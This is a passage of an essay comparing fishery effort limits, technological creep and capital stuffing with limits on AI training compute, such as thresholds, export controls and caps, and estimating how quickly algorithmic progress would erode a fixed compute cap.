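# Fishing effort limits, input substitution and what they suggest about limits on AI compute

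## Input limits and output limits in fisheries and in AI

A fishery regulator who wants boats to catch fewer fish can choose between two kinds of rule. An output control limits the catch, for instance by closing the season once the fleet has landed a set tonnage. An input control limits what fishers use to catch fish, such as the number of boats, their size or their days at sea. Regulators have relied on input controls for decades, and fleets have often responded by using more of whatever inputs the rule did not limit. Limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI) are also input controls. They leave other inputs, such as algorithms and data, unrestricted, so the history of fisheries regulation may help in judging their likely effects.

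### The open-access fishery

Both kinds of rule respond to a problem that the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon described in the 1950s. Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found, most clearly for lobster, that the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially while landings had not risen in years. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income left over after all costs, including an ordinary wage for the crew and an ordinary return on the boat. Good farmland earns rent for its owner. A fishing ground could earn it too, but nobody owns the ground or can keep newcomers out, so any surplus attracts more boats until none is left.

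Someone thinking of buying a boat compares the value of the average catch per boat with the cost of running one, and ignores the fish that the new boat will take away from everyone else. If E is the number of boats, L(E) the catch they can sustain year after year, p the price of fish and c the yearly cost of a boat, then boats keep entering until p × L(E)/E = c, when revenue only just covers cost. Rent is greatest with a smaller fleet, where the catch added by one more boat would just cover its cost, or p × L′(E) = c.

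In *Control of the Amount of Fishing by Catch Limits*, a paper for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Gulland gives an illustrative stock that shows the waste clearly. Without regulation, the fleet settles at 125 vessels and catches 56,000 tons a year. A fleet of 76 vessels would catch 60,000 tons. If 125 vessels is the break-even point, each vessel costs the equivalent of 448 tons of fish a year to run. In the smaller fleet, each vessel would land about 789 tons, and the fleet's total profit would be worth roughly 26,000 tons. The 49 extra vessels eliminate that profit and reduce the total catch by 4,000 tons. No owner made a mistake by entering, since each could expect at least to cover costs.

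Gordon called such a resource "common property". Choices' *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy* faults him for confusing common property, which a group shares under its own rules, with an unowned resource that anyone can use. The criticism seems right, and "open access" is the safer term. Fishers race when nobody controls who joins in and how hard they fish, not simply because they share a stock.

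Fixing the total catch protects the fish, but boats still compete for shares of it. Gréboval and Munro, in *Overcapitalization and Excess Capacity in World Fisheries*, distinguish "pure" open access, which has no rules, from "regulated" open access, in which the authorities hold the total harvest at a target but do not effectively control the fleet. Under regulated open access, a boat gets only what it lands before the season closes. Owners therefore buy better vessels and more gear, which shortens the season without adding to the total catch. In Antarctic whaling, this was called the "Whaling Olympics". An ordinary firm with excess capacity will eventually reduce it, because the firm bears the cost. Gréboval and Munro expect no such correction in a fishery, because the investment is rational for each owner even though it is wasteful for society.

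### Counting boats and counting fish

Pope's *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter of an FAO guidebook, defines input controls as restrictions on how intensively fishers use their gear. Most limit the number and size of vessels, the time they may fish, or the product of the two, which is fishing effort. In Bermuda's spiny lobster fishery, a very strict example, the government owns the only legal traps and leases out at most 300 a year, to at most 20 licence holders. The standard output control is the total allowable catch, the most fish that all vessels together may take from a stock in a season or year. Australia, Japan and New Zealand, for example, divide a total allowable catch of southern bluefin tuna among themselves.

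Regulators tend to limit inputs first because they are easier to see. Gulland observed that other fishermen can tell fairly clearly which vessels are working an area, and of what size and type, but not how much those vessels are catching. Environmental Defense Fund's *Types of Harvest Control Measures* says input controls also cost less to monitor, because nobody has to count all the fish. Catches are harder to measure because crews can throw low-value fish overboard before anyone weighs them, report one species as another, or sell lobster and salmon outside the recognised markets. The Faroe Islands introduced total allowable catches in 1994, but some fleets misreported what they caught and the industry rejected the limits. Two years later the islands were limiting days at sea instead.

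A catch limit also requires an estimate of how many fish there are. Pope gives the example of a limit set at half the estimated stock, which is not an abnormally high share. If scientists have overestimated the stock by 100 per cent, the fleet could take every fish without breaking the rule. Input controls carry less of this risk, because managers can judge over several years whether a given amount of fishing is sustainable.

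Regulators tend to limit inputs first, but not always. The North Pacific halibut fishery had catch quotas by about the 1930s, and the two international commissions for the North Atlantic also chose them in the 1960s. Gulland explains that the commissions could compare catches directly in tons, but nobody could say what mix of Portuguese dory vessels, English trawlers and Russian factory ships would divide effort fairly. Each fleet was also becoming more efficient at its own pace. Among schemes that give fishers secure rights, catch rights are now more common than effort rights, according to the review *Effort rights‐based management*. The review concludes that catch rights are superior in a narrow economic sense, but that the choice is much less clear once the costs of stock research, monitoring and enforcement are counted.

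### Why governments look at compute

Compute is the computing work used to develop or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers of the kind that AI chips process. A developer's total is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds, much as fishing effort is vessels times days. If 20,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they would take a little under five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the training compute of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of its successor GPT-4 as about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

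Training is the process by which a model learns from data. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but a popular model performs an enormous number of inferences, and Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A regulation that counts only training compute therefore leaves out the larger part of the total.

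The fullest early statement of the case for regulating compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rest it on four properties:

- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts and fills part of a large data centre.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut other people off from it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once its inventors have published it.
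- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory.
- Few companies supply it. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend.

Belfield also compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three.

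Sastry and colleagues also score the other inputs to AI, and its output, on the same four properties. Compute rates high on all four. The trained model, which is the output, rates low on detectability and quantifiability. Gulland made a very similar point about vessels and catches. In both fields the regulator cares about the output but targets an input because it is easier to observe.

The visibility of compute matters because compute has affected what models can do. The compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, and performance on the training objective has improved in a regular way as compute has grown. Still, Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and say it could mislead for reasons such as better algorithms and cheap improvements to a model after training. Measuring compute in FLOP gives regulators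 a common unit, which the North Atlantic commissions lacked for comparing dories with factory ships. The commissions also struggled with unequal efficiency, and a common unit does not solve that problem, because developers can differ in how well they use their compute.

### Four kinds of compute limit

The phrase "compute limit" covers four different policies, and arguments about one of them often do not apply to the rest.

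Some proposals for an international agreement on AI include a cap on training runs, which limits the FLOP that a developer may use to train a model. This cap is the closest AI equivalent to a limit on fishing effort.

A cap on hardware instead limits the number of chips or how they can work together. Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical limit on chip-to-chip networking. A very large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so it would be impractical with chips that could link up only in small groups. A ceiling on the number of chips, like a ceiling on the number of boats, still lets the owner run the same machines for longer.

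Export controls restrict who may buy chips but don't limit how many chips anyone else can buy. On October 7, 2022, the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and put strict controls on the equipment for making them. It revised the rules in October 2023. The controls exempted consumer products such as gaming chips. A fisheries equivalent would be a rule barring one country's fleet from buying large engines.

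A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin, but it does not forbid anyone from exceeding that amount. Belfield explains that governments would rather tie scrutiny to dangerous capabilities, but compute is attractive because developers can estimate it before training a model, whereas the model's capabilities often become known only afterwards. An American executive order of October 2023 required reports to the government above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

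Thresholds are the most visible compute limits in legislation as of December 2026. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page presents as consolidated to July 27, 2026, sets the criteria for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that carries extra duties. According to DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that number without a new act of parliament, and it can also designate a model based on its capabilities. A much lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) puts it at 10²³ FLOP,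 combined with tests of what the model can generate and how wide a range of tasks it can perform, and notes that models on either side of the line may be exceptions.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the duties fall only on developers that also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The duties are mainly to publish and report information. For example,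 developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for large developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A company that meets its duties under the European or the Californian law may train as large a model as it can afford. As far as public sources show, no government has a general cap on training compute in force. The fisheries evidence applies most directly to the two proposed kinds of cap, which nobody has tried yet. It applies partly to export controls, and to thresholds mainly because developers may arrange their work to stay below them.

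### Racing for fish and racing for a lead

Applying lessons from fishing limits to AI compute is an argument by analogy, and writers on AI governance have mostly used other analogies. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium. Belfield draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Fisheries come up only indirectly, when Sastry and colleagues credit the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on managing commons for their emphasis on visibility and enforcement. It is uncertain whether anyone has published a full comparison of fishing effort limits with compute limits.

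The nuclear comparison explains well why a regulator might watch a scarce physical input. Fisheries provide a long record, which the nuclear case lacks, of commercial competitors who faced a limit on one input but could still invest in the others.

Fishers and AI developers have different motives for competing, however. Fishers race for a shared stock that shrinks as they take from it, while AI developers race for a lead. One company's training run does not reduce the capability that others can achieve, and its published methods may even help its rivals. Chips are scarce, and two developers cannot use the same chip at once, but developers want chips as a means of gaining the lead. Developers and countries fear being second. Vermeer cites several authors who warn that falling behind in AI could harm economic competitiveness and national security.

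This difference affects who gains from a limit. In Gulland's example, each boat in a fleet of 76 lands far more fish than each boat in a fleet of 125, so the owners who remain have a selfish reason to keep the limit. A cap on compute would not make each remaining FLOP more productive in that way. Its main intended benefit, lower risk, would go to everybody, including those who did not comply. Developers might still welcome a cap that bound all their rivals equally, since they could spend less on keeping up. But that benefit depends on every serious competitor being bound by the cap, and a developer who suspected that a rival was not would have good reason to look for other ways to stay ahead.

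## Nominal and effective effort: how a fixed limit loosens over time

A limit on an input can weaken even if everyone obeys it and nobody looks for a way around it. Suppose a regulator allows 100 boats to fish for 200 days a year each. Twenty years later the fleet still fishes 20,000 vessel-days a year, but the skippers now have satellite navigation, better sonar and lighter nets, so they catch a larger share of the stock each day.

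Fishery scientists describe this with the catch equation:

C = q × E × D

In the equation C = q × E × D, C is the catch, E is fishing effort, and D is the density of fish on the fishing grounds, which represents the size of the stock. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, defines q, or catchability, as the proportion of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Multiplying q by E therefore gives roughly the share of the stock that the whole fleet takes, known as fishing mortality. If one vessel-day removes a hundred-thousandth of the stock, 20,000 vessel-days remove about 20 per cent. If q then rises by 3.2 per cent a year, the same 20,000 days remove almost 38 per cent twenty years later. Fishing mortality rises with q even though the regulator has fixed E.

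Nominal effort is fishing effort as the rule counts it, for example in vessel-days. Effective effort measures the same activity by the share of the stock it removes. In *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, Eigaard (2010) notes that regulators can measure the number, size and engine power of vessels and their days at sea, but cannot readily measure the contribution of electronics, deck equipment or a skipper's skill. A rule about boats and days therefore does not limit that contribution.

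Technological creep is the rise in effective effort per unit of nominal effort as technology improves. Owners sometimes speed it up by adding equipment because the rule limits their fishing days, but it also happens without any such response.

### How fast catchability rises

Most improvements are modest on their own, but their effects generally multiply together. Hoyle cites measurements from prawn trawlers in northern Australia, where a GPS receiver raised fishing power by 4 per cent. Boats that also had a plotter, which shows the vessel's track on a chart, had 7 per cent more fishing power than boats with neither device in the first year, 9 per cent more in the second and 12 per cent more in the third, as skippers learned to use it. Twin trawling, in which a boat tows two nets side by side, widens the path the gear sweeps by about a third.

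Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia analysed more than 50 studies and found that fishing power rose by an average of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, ten boats have the fishing power after 35 years that twenty had at the start. Counting improvements in electronics, gear, engines, deck equipment and catch handling together gives a higher average of 3.2 per cent a year.

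Both figures may be too low. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, report measured rates of 2 to 8 per cent a year and expect most of them to be underestimates, because each measurement covers only some of the relevant technology. Their paper *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep* (2020) also discusses this bias. Their model of the world's fisheries best reproduces historical catches if catchability rises by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years, catchability is 2.7 times its starting level at 2 per cent a year and 11.5 times at 5 per cent. However, the 5 per cent comes from fitting a global model rather than from measurements on boats, so it could partly reflect errors elsewhere in the model.

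Their argument about the direction of the bias is more convincing than the exact number, and Hoyle reaches the same view by examining how analysts estimate creep. Some compare the catches of boats with and without a piece of equipment, but they usually have records of only the major items, and if a whole fleet adopts a device quickly, they soon have no boats without it to compare. Others measure what happens when new boats replace old ones, which misses anything that owners install on the boats they keep. For Japanese longliners near the Pacific islands, the second method gave only 0.7 to 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 1998. Hoyle concludes that zero creep is rarely plausible. Even so, scientists at a 2020 meeting on Indian Ocean tuna could not agree on how to represent creep in their skipjack assessment.

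Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery has unusually detailed records, including annual surveys of the trawlers' gear. Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series*, report that fishing power has risen six-fold since 1970, which is about 3.6 per cent a year. About half of the increase came from trawlers being able to sweep a larger area of seabed. The share of boats towing four nets instead of two rose from 28 per cent in 2008 to 96 per cent in 2021. Average engine power increased from 378 to 450 kilowatts between 2008 and 2022, and owners switched to thinner netting, which probably creates less drag. More accurate navigation had the most influence among the other factors.

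The six-fold figure is less certain than the gear surveys behind it. Boats in this fishery generally adopt a new device within three years of its appearing, which makes it hard to tell statistically whether catches rose because of the device or because there were more prawns. Analysts therefore fixed the effects of radar, autopilots and early echo sounders at values chosen in consultation with the industry. Earlier tests that estimated these effects from the data always produced a smaller rise.

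The fishery had more than 300 vessels in the 1970s and 1980s and has about 52 today. If each of the 52 is roughly six times as powerful as a 1970 boat, the current fleet can do as much fishing in a day as about 312 boats from 1970.

### Tightening merely to stand still

A regulator who wants constant fishing pressure has to cut nominal effort as catchability rises. Scherrer and Galbraith set the effort target equal to the desired fishing mortality divided by current catchability. If catchability creeps up by 3.2 per cent a year, the allowance has to shrink by 3.1 per cent a year, and the 20,000 vessel-days fall to about 10,700 after twenty years.

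Cuts to a fleet that look substantial can be too small to offset gains in efficiency. The European Union ran schemes to decommission fishing vessels, but if efficiency rose by 3 per cent a year, as the European Commission assumed, the fleet's effective capacity kept growing. Eigaard adds that the vessels leaving a fleet under such schemes are often the oldest and least efficient, so removing a tenth of the boats removes less than a tenth of the fishing power.

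Even a correctly calculated effort limit may not be enough if enforcement is weak. In Scherrer and Galbraith's model, effort responds both to profit, which draws more boats in, and to regulation, which moves effort towards the target. Profit has a weight of e^(−S) and regulation a weight of 1 − e^(−S), where S is the strength of enforcement. Profit's weight is 5 per cent under weak regulation (S = 3) and below 0.005 per cent under strong regulation (S = 10).

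The simulated regulator adjusts the effort target every year to correct perfectly for creep, but weak regulation still fails. As catchability rises by 5 per cent a year, fishing becomes more profitable, until a constant level of enforcement can no longer contain the incentive to overfish. The researchers call this a "Red Queen race", after the hypothesis in ecology that organisms must keep evolving to keep up with their competitors and predators. Global catches under weak regulation stay close to those under strong regulation until the middle of the century, then fall to about 50 million tonnes a year by 2100, while catches under strong regulation level off at about 150 million. When the researchers freeze technology at its 2020 level, weak and strong regulation produce similar results.

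The simulation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Nobody can measure S directly, and the 5 per cent rate is an assumption about the rest of the century. Strong regulation does seem achievable, because S = 10 reproduces the record of Alaska's fisheries. Regulators there have held fishing mortality near a fixed, cautious level since the late 1980s, mainly with strict quotas.

Creep is also easy to miss. Dividing the catch equation by effort shows that the catch per day equals q × D. If catchability rises by 3.2 per cent a year while the stock shrinks by 3.1 per cent, the catch per day does not change. After twenty years nearly half the fish have gone, but the logbooks still show the same catch per day. Scientists who ignore creep therefore overestimate the stock, and a catch limit based on their estimate will be too high.

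Instead of cutting E, a regulator can hold q down. Hoyle mentions an extreme case, the Dutch herring fisheries of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, where the law blocked technical change and almost no innovation occurred for more than 300 years. A modern regulator can ban a device from boats but has little influence over whether it is invented, since fishing fleets get much of their technology, such as positioning systems and new materials, from other industries.

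### Effective compute

Better algorithms do for compute what better gear does for fishing days. Effective compute is the compute that a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = A × C

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the number of FLOP and A is efficiency relative to some reference method. Algorithmic progress is the growth of A. If a new method achieves the same result as the old one with a third of the compute, A has tripled, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. A compute cap limits C but not A.

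*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of estimates in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the low end of that range is far faster than anything in fisheries. Catchability that rises by 3.2 per cent a year takes 35 years to triple.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. For language models, it cites a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others, which judged hundreds of historical systems by how well they predict text. That analysis found a gain of 2.8× a year and a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

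A newer estimate uses a much broader test of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Looking at the models with the best algorithms, instead of those with the highest capability, gave about 9×.

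These results are very uncertain, with ranges of 1× to 50× for the first and 3× to 40× for the second. Much of the uncertainty comes from k. When k is low, compute contributes little, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms, and the exponential magnifies the difference. The LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20 implies 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

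Benchmarks also capture improvements that measures of text prediction miss, such as those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was equivalent to about ten times more training compute, although the models cost much more to run. The higher figures are probably not just measurement error, because they include more kinds of progress. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would want to count them too.

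The 22,000× estimate could also be too high, because developers adopted better algorithms in the same years as they bought more chips, and statistical methods have difficulty separating the two. According to one critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

In the 2026 version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They began with ablations on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. In these experiments, they removed or replaced one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps made almost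 no difference.

Together, the changes made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then multiplied the 7.9× by estimates from other work for three things they had not tested: 2× for "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network at a time; 3× for better data; and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. The result was 75.8×, about 1/290 of 22,000×.

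One possible explanation was that their models were too small to show the full benefit. The next experiments therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A model's prediction error, above some minimum that no model can beat, falls as a power of compute:

error = a × C^(−α)

Suppose a new algorithm has a larger exponent, α′, than the old algorithm's α. To match the old algorithm running on compute C, it needs compute proportional to C^(α/α′), so its advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/α′). If the exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale.

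Transformers and LSTMs had clearly different exponents. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy error threshold and 29× at a harder one, and the fitted curves imply about 77× at the training budgets of 2017. But when the researchers reversed four improvements made after 2017, the resulting "Retro Transformer" scaled almost exactly like the modern version, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any size.

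Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a 352× gain for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000× remains unexplained.

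The evidence for small gains at small scale is fairly direct. The 3,360× figure is much less certain, because it extrapolates from tiny models to compute budgets far beyond any the researchers used, and it is sensitive to the LSTM exponent. The researchers acknowledge that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops at inventions from 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and recent advances in reinforcement learning.

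If the finding holds, a compute cap could slow the algorithmic progress that loosens it. Part of that apparently steady progress would come from growing compute budgets, which have risen by about 4.1× a year for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithms but ever more compute. The series gains 63 per cent in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Under a fixed cap, the 63 per cent gain would also drop to zero. A cap could also make new methods harder to invent, because researchers need compute to develop them, and harder to recognise, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

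Fishing limits have no comparable effect, since a cap on vessel-days doesn't make sonar less useful. In AI, the size of the effect would depend on where the cap was set. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only 20×, less than the 32× improvement in hardware over ten years. A cap near today's largest runs would let developers work at a scale where one new architecture could bring a very large gain, as the Transformer did. Creep under such a cap might be slower on average but come in sudden jumps, which would be harder for a regulator to plan for than a steady rate.

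### How long a fixed cap would last

Suppose a regulator caps compute at a tenth of the amount that would be enough to produce a dangerous model with today's methods. The cap no longer prevents a dangerous model once algorithms are ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, that takes log(10)/log(g) years. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator must cut the cap by a fraction 1 − 1/g each year. The same formulas apply to a fishing limit set at a tenth of a dangerous level of effort.

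| Yearly improvement | Time until the limit expires | Yearly cut that keeps it equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (catchability) | 73 years | 3% |
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.1 years | 52% |
| 3× (low end of Barnett's range) | 2.1 years | 67% |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 83% |
| 60× (high end of Barnett's range) | under 7 months | 98% |

Setting the cap at a hundredth of the dangerous level, instead of a tenth, only doubles the time it lasts, to 4.2 years at 3× a year. Officials may also misjudge the rate. If they cut the cap by 67 per cent a year on the assumption of 3× and the true rate is 60×, permitted effective compute still grows twenty-fold every year.

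All of these figures take past rates of progress as a starting point and assume that a cap would not change them. The evidence on scale suggests that a cap might slow progress, which would make the limit last longer. Progress could also speed up if developers who could no longer buy more compute spent the money on better algorithms, or if AI systems took over more of the research.

### A permanent ceiling or a delay

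The effect of creep on a limit depends on the limit's purpose. A fishing limit usually has to be a permanent ceiling because the fish need protection every year. A compute cap could be a permanent ceiling on capability or a way to gain time, for example for safety research or negotiations between countries.

A permanent limit has to be lowered repeatedly to keep the same effect. After ten years of creep at 3.2 per cent a year, a fishing limit needs to be 27 per cent lower. After ten years of creep at 3× a year, a compute cap that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to be about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than the training compute of GPT-2. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

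A lapsed compute cap would also be harder to repair than a lapsed fishing limit. Fishery regulators who notice creep late can often cut fishing and let the stock rebuild. A compute cap that lapsed for a few months could fail permanently, because someone could train a dangerous model in that time. Barnett argues that it may then be impossible to prove to other states that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a surviving copy would need only a few to run.

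Creep determines how much time a cap can gain for other work. Suppose the leading developer is already training at the cap, and the dangerous level of effective compute is ten times higher. Without a cap, compute would keep growing by 4.1× a year while algorithms improved by 3× a year, and the developer would reach the dangerous level in about 11 months. With the cap, it takes 2.1 years, roughly 14 months longer. If algorithms improve by only 2.1× a year, the cap gains two years. If they improve by 60×, it gains less than two months. The cap does not need to be permanent, but the other work has to be finished in the time gained.

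Governments could also try to slow the creep itself, much as Dutch law once did for herring boats. Barnett's plan would cap training and restrict research that would undermine the cap, such as work on raising general AI capabilities. He expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind, and concedes that verifying them across borders may be difficult.

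## Capital stuffing: how fleets replaced the limited input

Creep happens anyway, but boat owners also respond to the limit itself. Once a regulator fixes the number of licensed boats, licences become scarce, and each holder gains by using as much catching power per licence as the rules allow. Owners build bigger boats if the regulator limits only the number of boats, and fit stronger engines or tow more net if it also limits tonnage.

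Economists use the term "capital stuffing" for adding unrestricted inputs to a restricted one because the rule makes the restricted input scarce. Rettig's *Practices and Problems with Licence Limitation in the USA and Canada* discussed it in the early 1980s as part of economists' main criticism of licence limits. Rettig defined it as a tendency for capital spending to rise relative to whatever component of effort the regulator has limited, and paired it with "seepage", the return of effective effort after a cut in nominal effort. By 1985 the term had appeared in the title of a journal article, Townsend's *On "Capital-Stuffing" in Regulated Fisheries*.

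The reasoning requires at least three inputs: the fish, which are free to whoever catches them first; an input the regulator cuts, such as the number of boats; and an input the rule leaves unrestricted. If the catch is still worth as much as before, each remaining boat earns more, and its owner can profitably buy more of the unrestricted input. The incentive is therefore strongest where a limit has begun to restore profits. The FAO describes the same sequence after government buybacks of boats, when the remaining owners have both better catches and more money to invest.

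The FAO reserves the term "capital stuffing" for increases in a vessel's horsepower, length, breadth or tonnage, and lists changes in gear and new technology separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* applies it to any upgrading of the vessels left after a buyback. Rettig's broader meaning is more useful, because whether an owner adds engine power or net depends mostly on which of them the regulator counts.

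### Telling it apart from creep and from redundant boats

Creep and capital stuffing both raise effective effort per unit of nominal effort, so they look much the same in a logbook. They differ in what the owner would have done without the rule. A skipper who buys satellite navigation to save time would buy it in an unregulated fishery too, but an owner who tows extra net because the rules keep the boat small would have preferred a larger boat and less net.

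New technology also usually makes a tonne of fish cheaper to catch, whereas capital stuffing makes it more expensive than it would be if owners could freely choose their mix of inputs. A single purchase can involve both.

Redundant boats are a separate source of waste. The 49 extra vessels in Gulland's example would be unnecessary even if each had the ideal combination of hull, engine and gear. A licence limit that starts from the existing fleet leaves such boats in place. Capital stuffing then makes more boats redundant, because fewer are needed to take the same catch when each is more powerful.

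### Salmon boats in British Columbia

Governments have limited fishing boats for centuries. Rettig mentions a New York ordinance of 1679 that restricted the vessels harvesting oysters in one area, and an 1889 limit on boats on British Columbia's Fraser River. Most early schemes were local or short-lived. Canada introduced one of the first lasting programmes at the end of the 1960s, for salmon in British Columbia, and economists have studied it closely.

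From the 1969 season, the federal government licensed only vessels already established in the fishery. It issued about 5,800 licences, and Dupont (1989) writes in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries* that this number had "no claim to optimality". Owners could still replace an old boat, and they often chose a larger one, so in 1971 the fisheries department also limited tonnage. Under the ton-for-ton rule, an owner who wanted a boat twice as large had to retire two old ones instead of one. Further rules placed restrictions on transferring licences to types of gear with more fishing power for their size. Dupont describes the rest of the decade as successive rounds of regulation and fishermen's efforts to get around it.

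Tonnage measures the size of a hull but is a poor guide to the nets, electronics and crew on board, all of which owners could add to. Peter Pearse and James Wilen examined the programme in 1979 and found that redundant capital in the fleet was still growing, but more slowly than before the controls. A limit that owners could partly get around therefore seems to have been better than none, although the finding is sometimes reported as a plain failure. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much better, because fish prices and much else also changed.

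In 1982 a royal commission under Pearse recommended cutting the fleet by half within ten years, to about 2,500 vessels. The remaining owners would pay royalties on their catch, which would leave less profit to attract further investment. According to Dupont, pressure from interest groups prevented the cut. *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (Muse 1999) describes the Mifflin Plan of 1996, under which the government spent C$80 million buying back and retiring licences and allowed owners to combine several. A second round of purchases followed in 1998, almost thirty years after Canada first limited the fleet.

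### Three limited inputs in the Northern Prawn Fishery

Australian regulators went further and twice changed which input they limited. In the Northern Prawn Fishery, which covers the tropical coast from Queensland to Western Australia, they first limited the number of boats, then the size of hulls and engines, and then the length of the nets.

The limit on boats began in 1977 with a three-year freeze on new licences. Jarrett, in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights*, reports that the government issued 292 licences although only 145 trawlers had fished the year before. Owners could also move a licence from a small trawler to a large one. Between July 1977 and June 1982, shipyards built 117 trawlers under a government subsidy available only for boats above a minimum size. Some of the growth in boat size was therefore a response to the subsidy rather than the freeze.

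In 1984 the regulators gave each trawler one unit for the right to fish and a number of "A-units", calculated by adding the size of its hull to the power of its engine. Anyone who wanted a bigger boat had to buy A-units from another owner, and the total of 133,269 could not rise. Buybacks reduced the total over the following years. In April 1993 the government made owners surrender almost 31 per cent of the remaining units, which brought the total down to 53,844. The number of active boats fell from 171 to 124 in a year. The fleet had lost 60 per cent of its capacity as measured in A-units.

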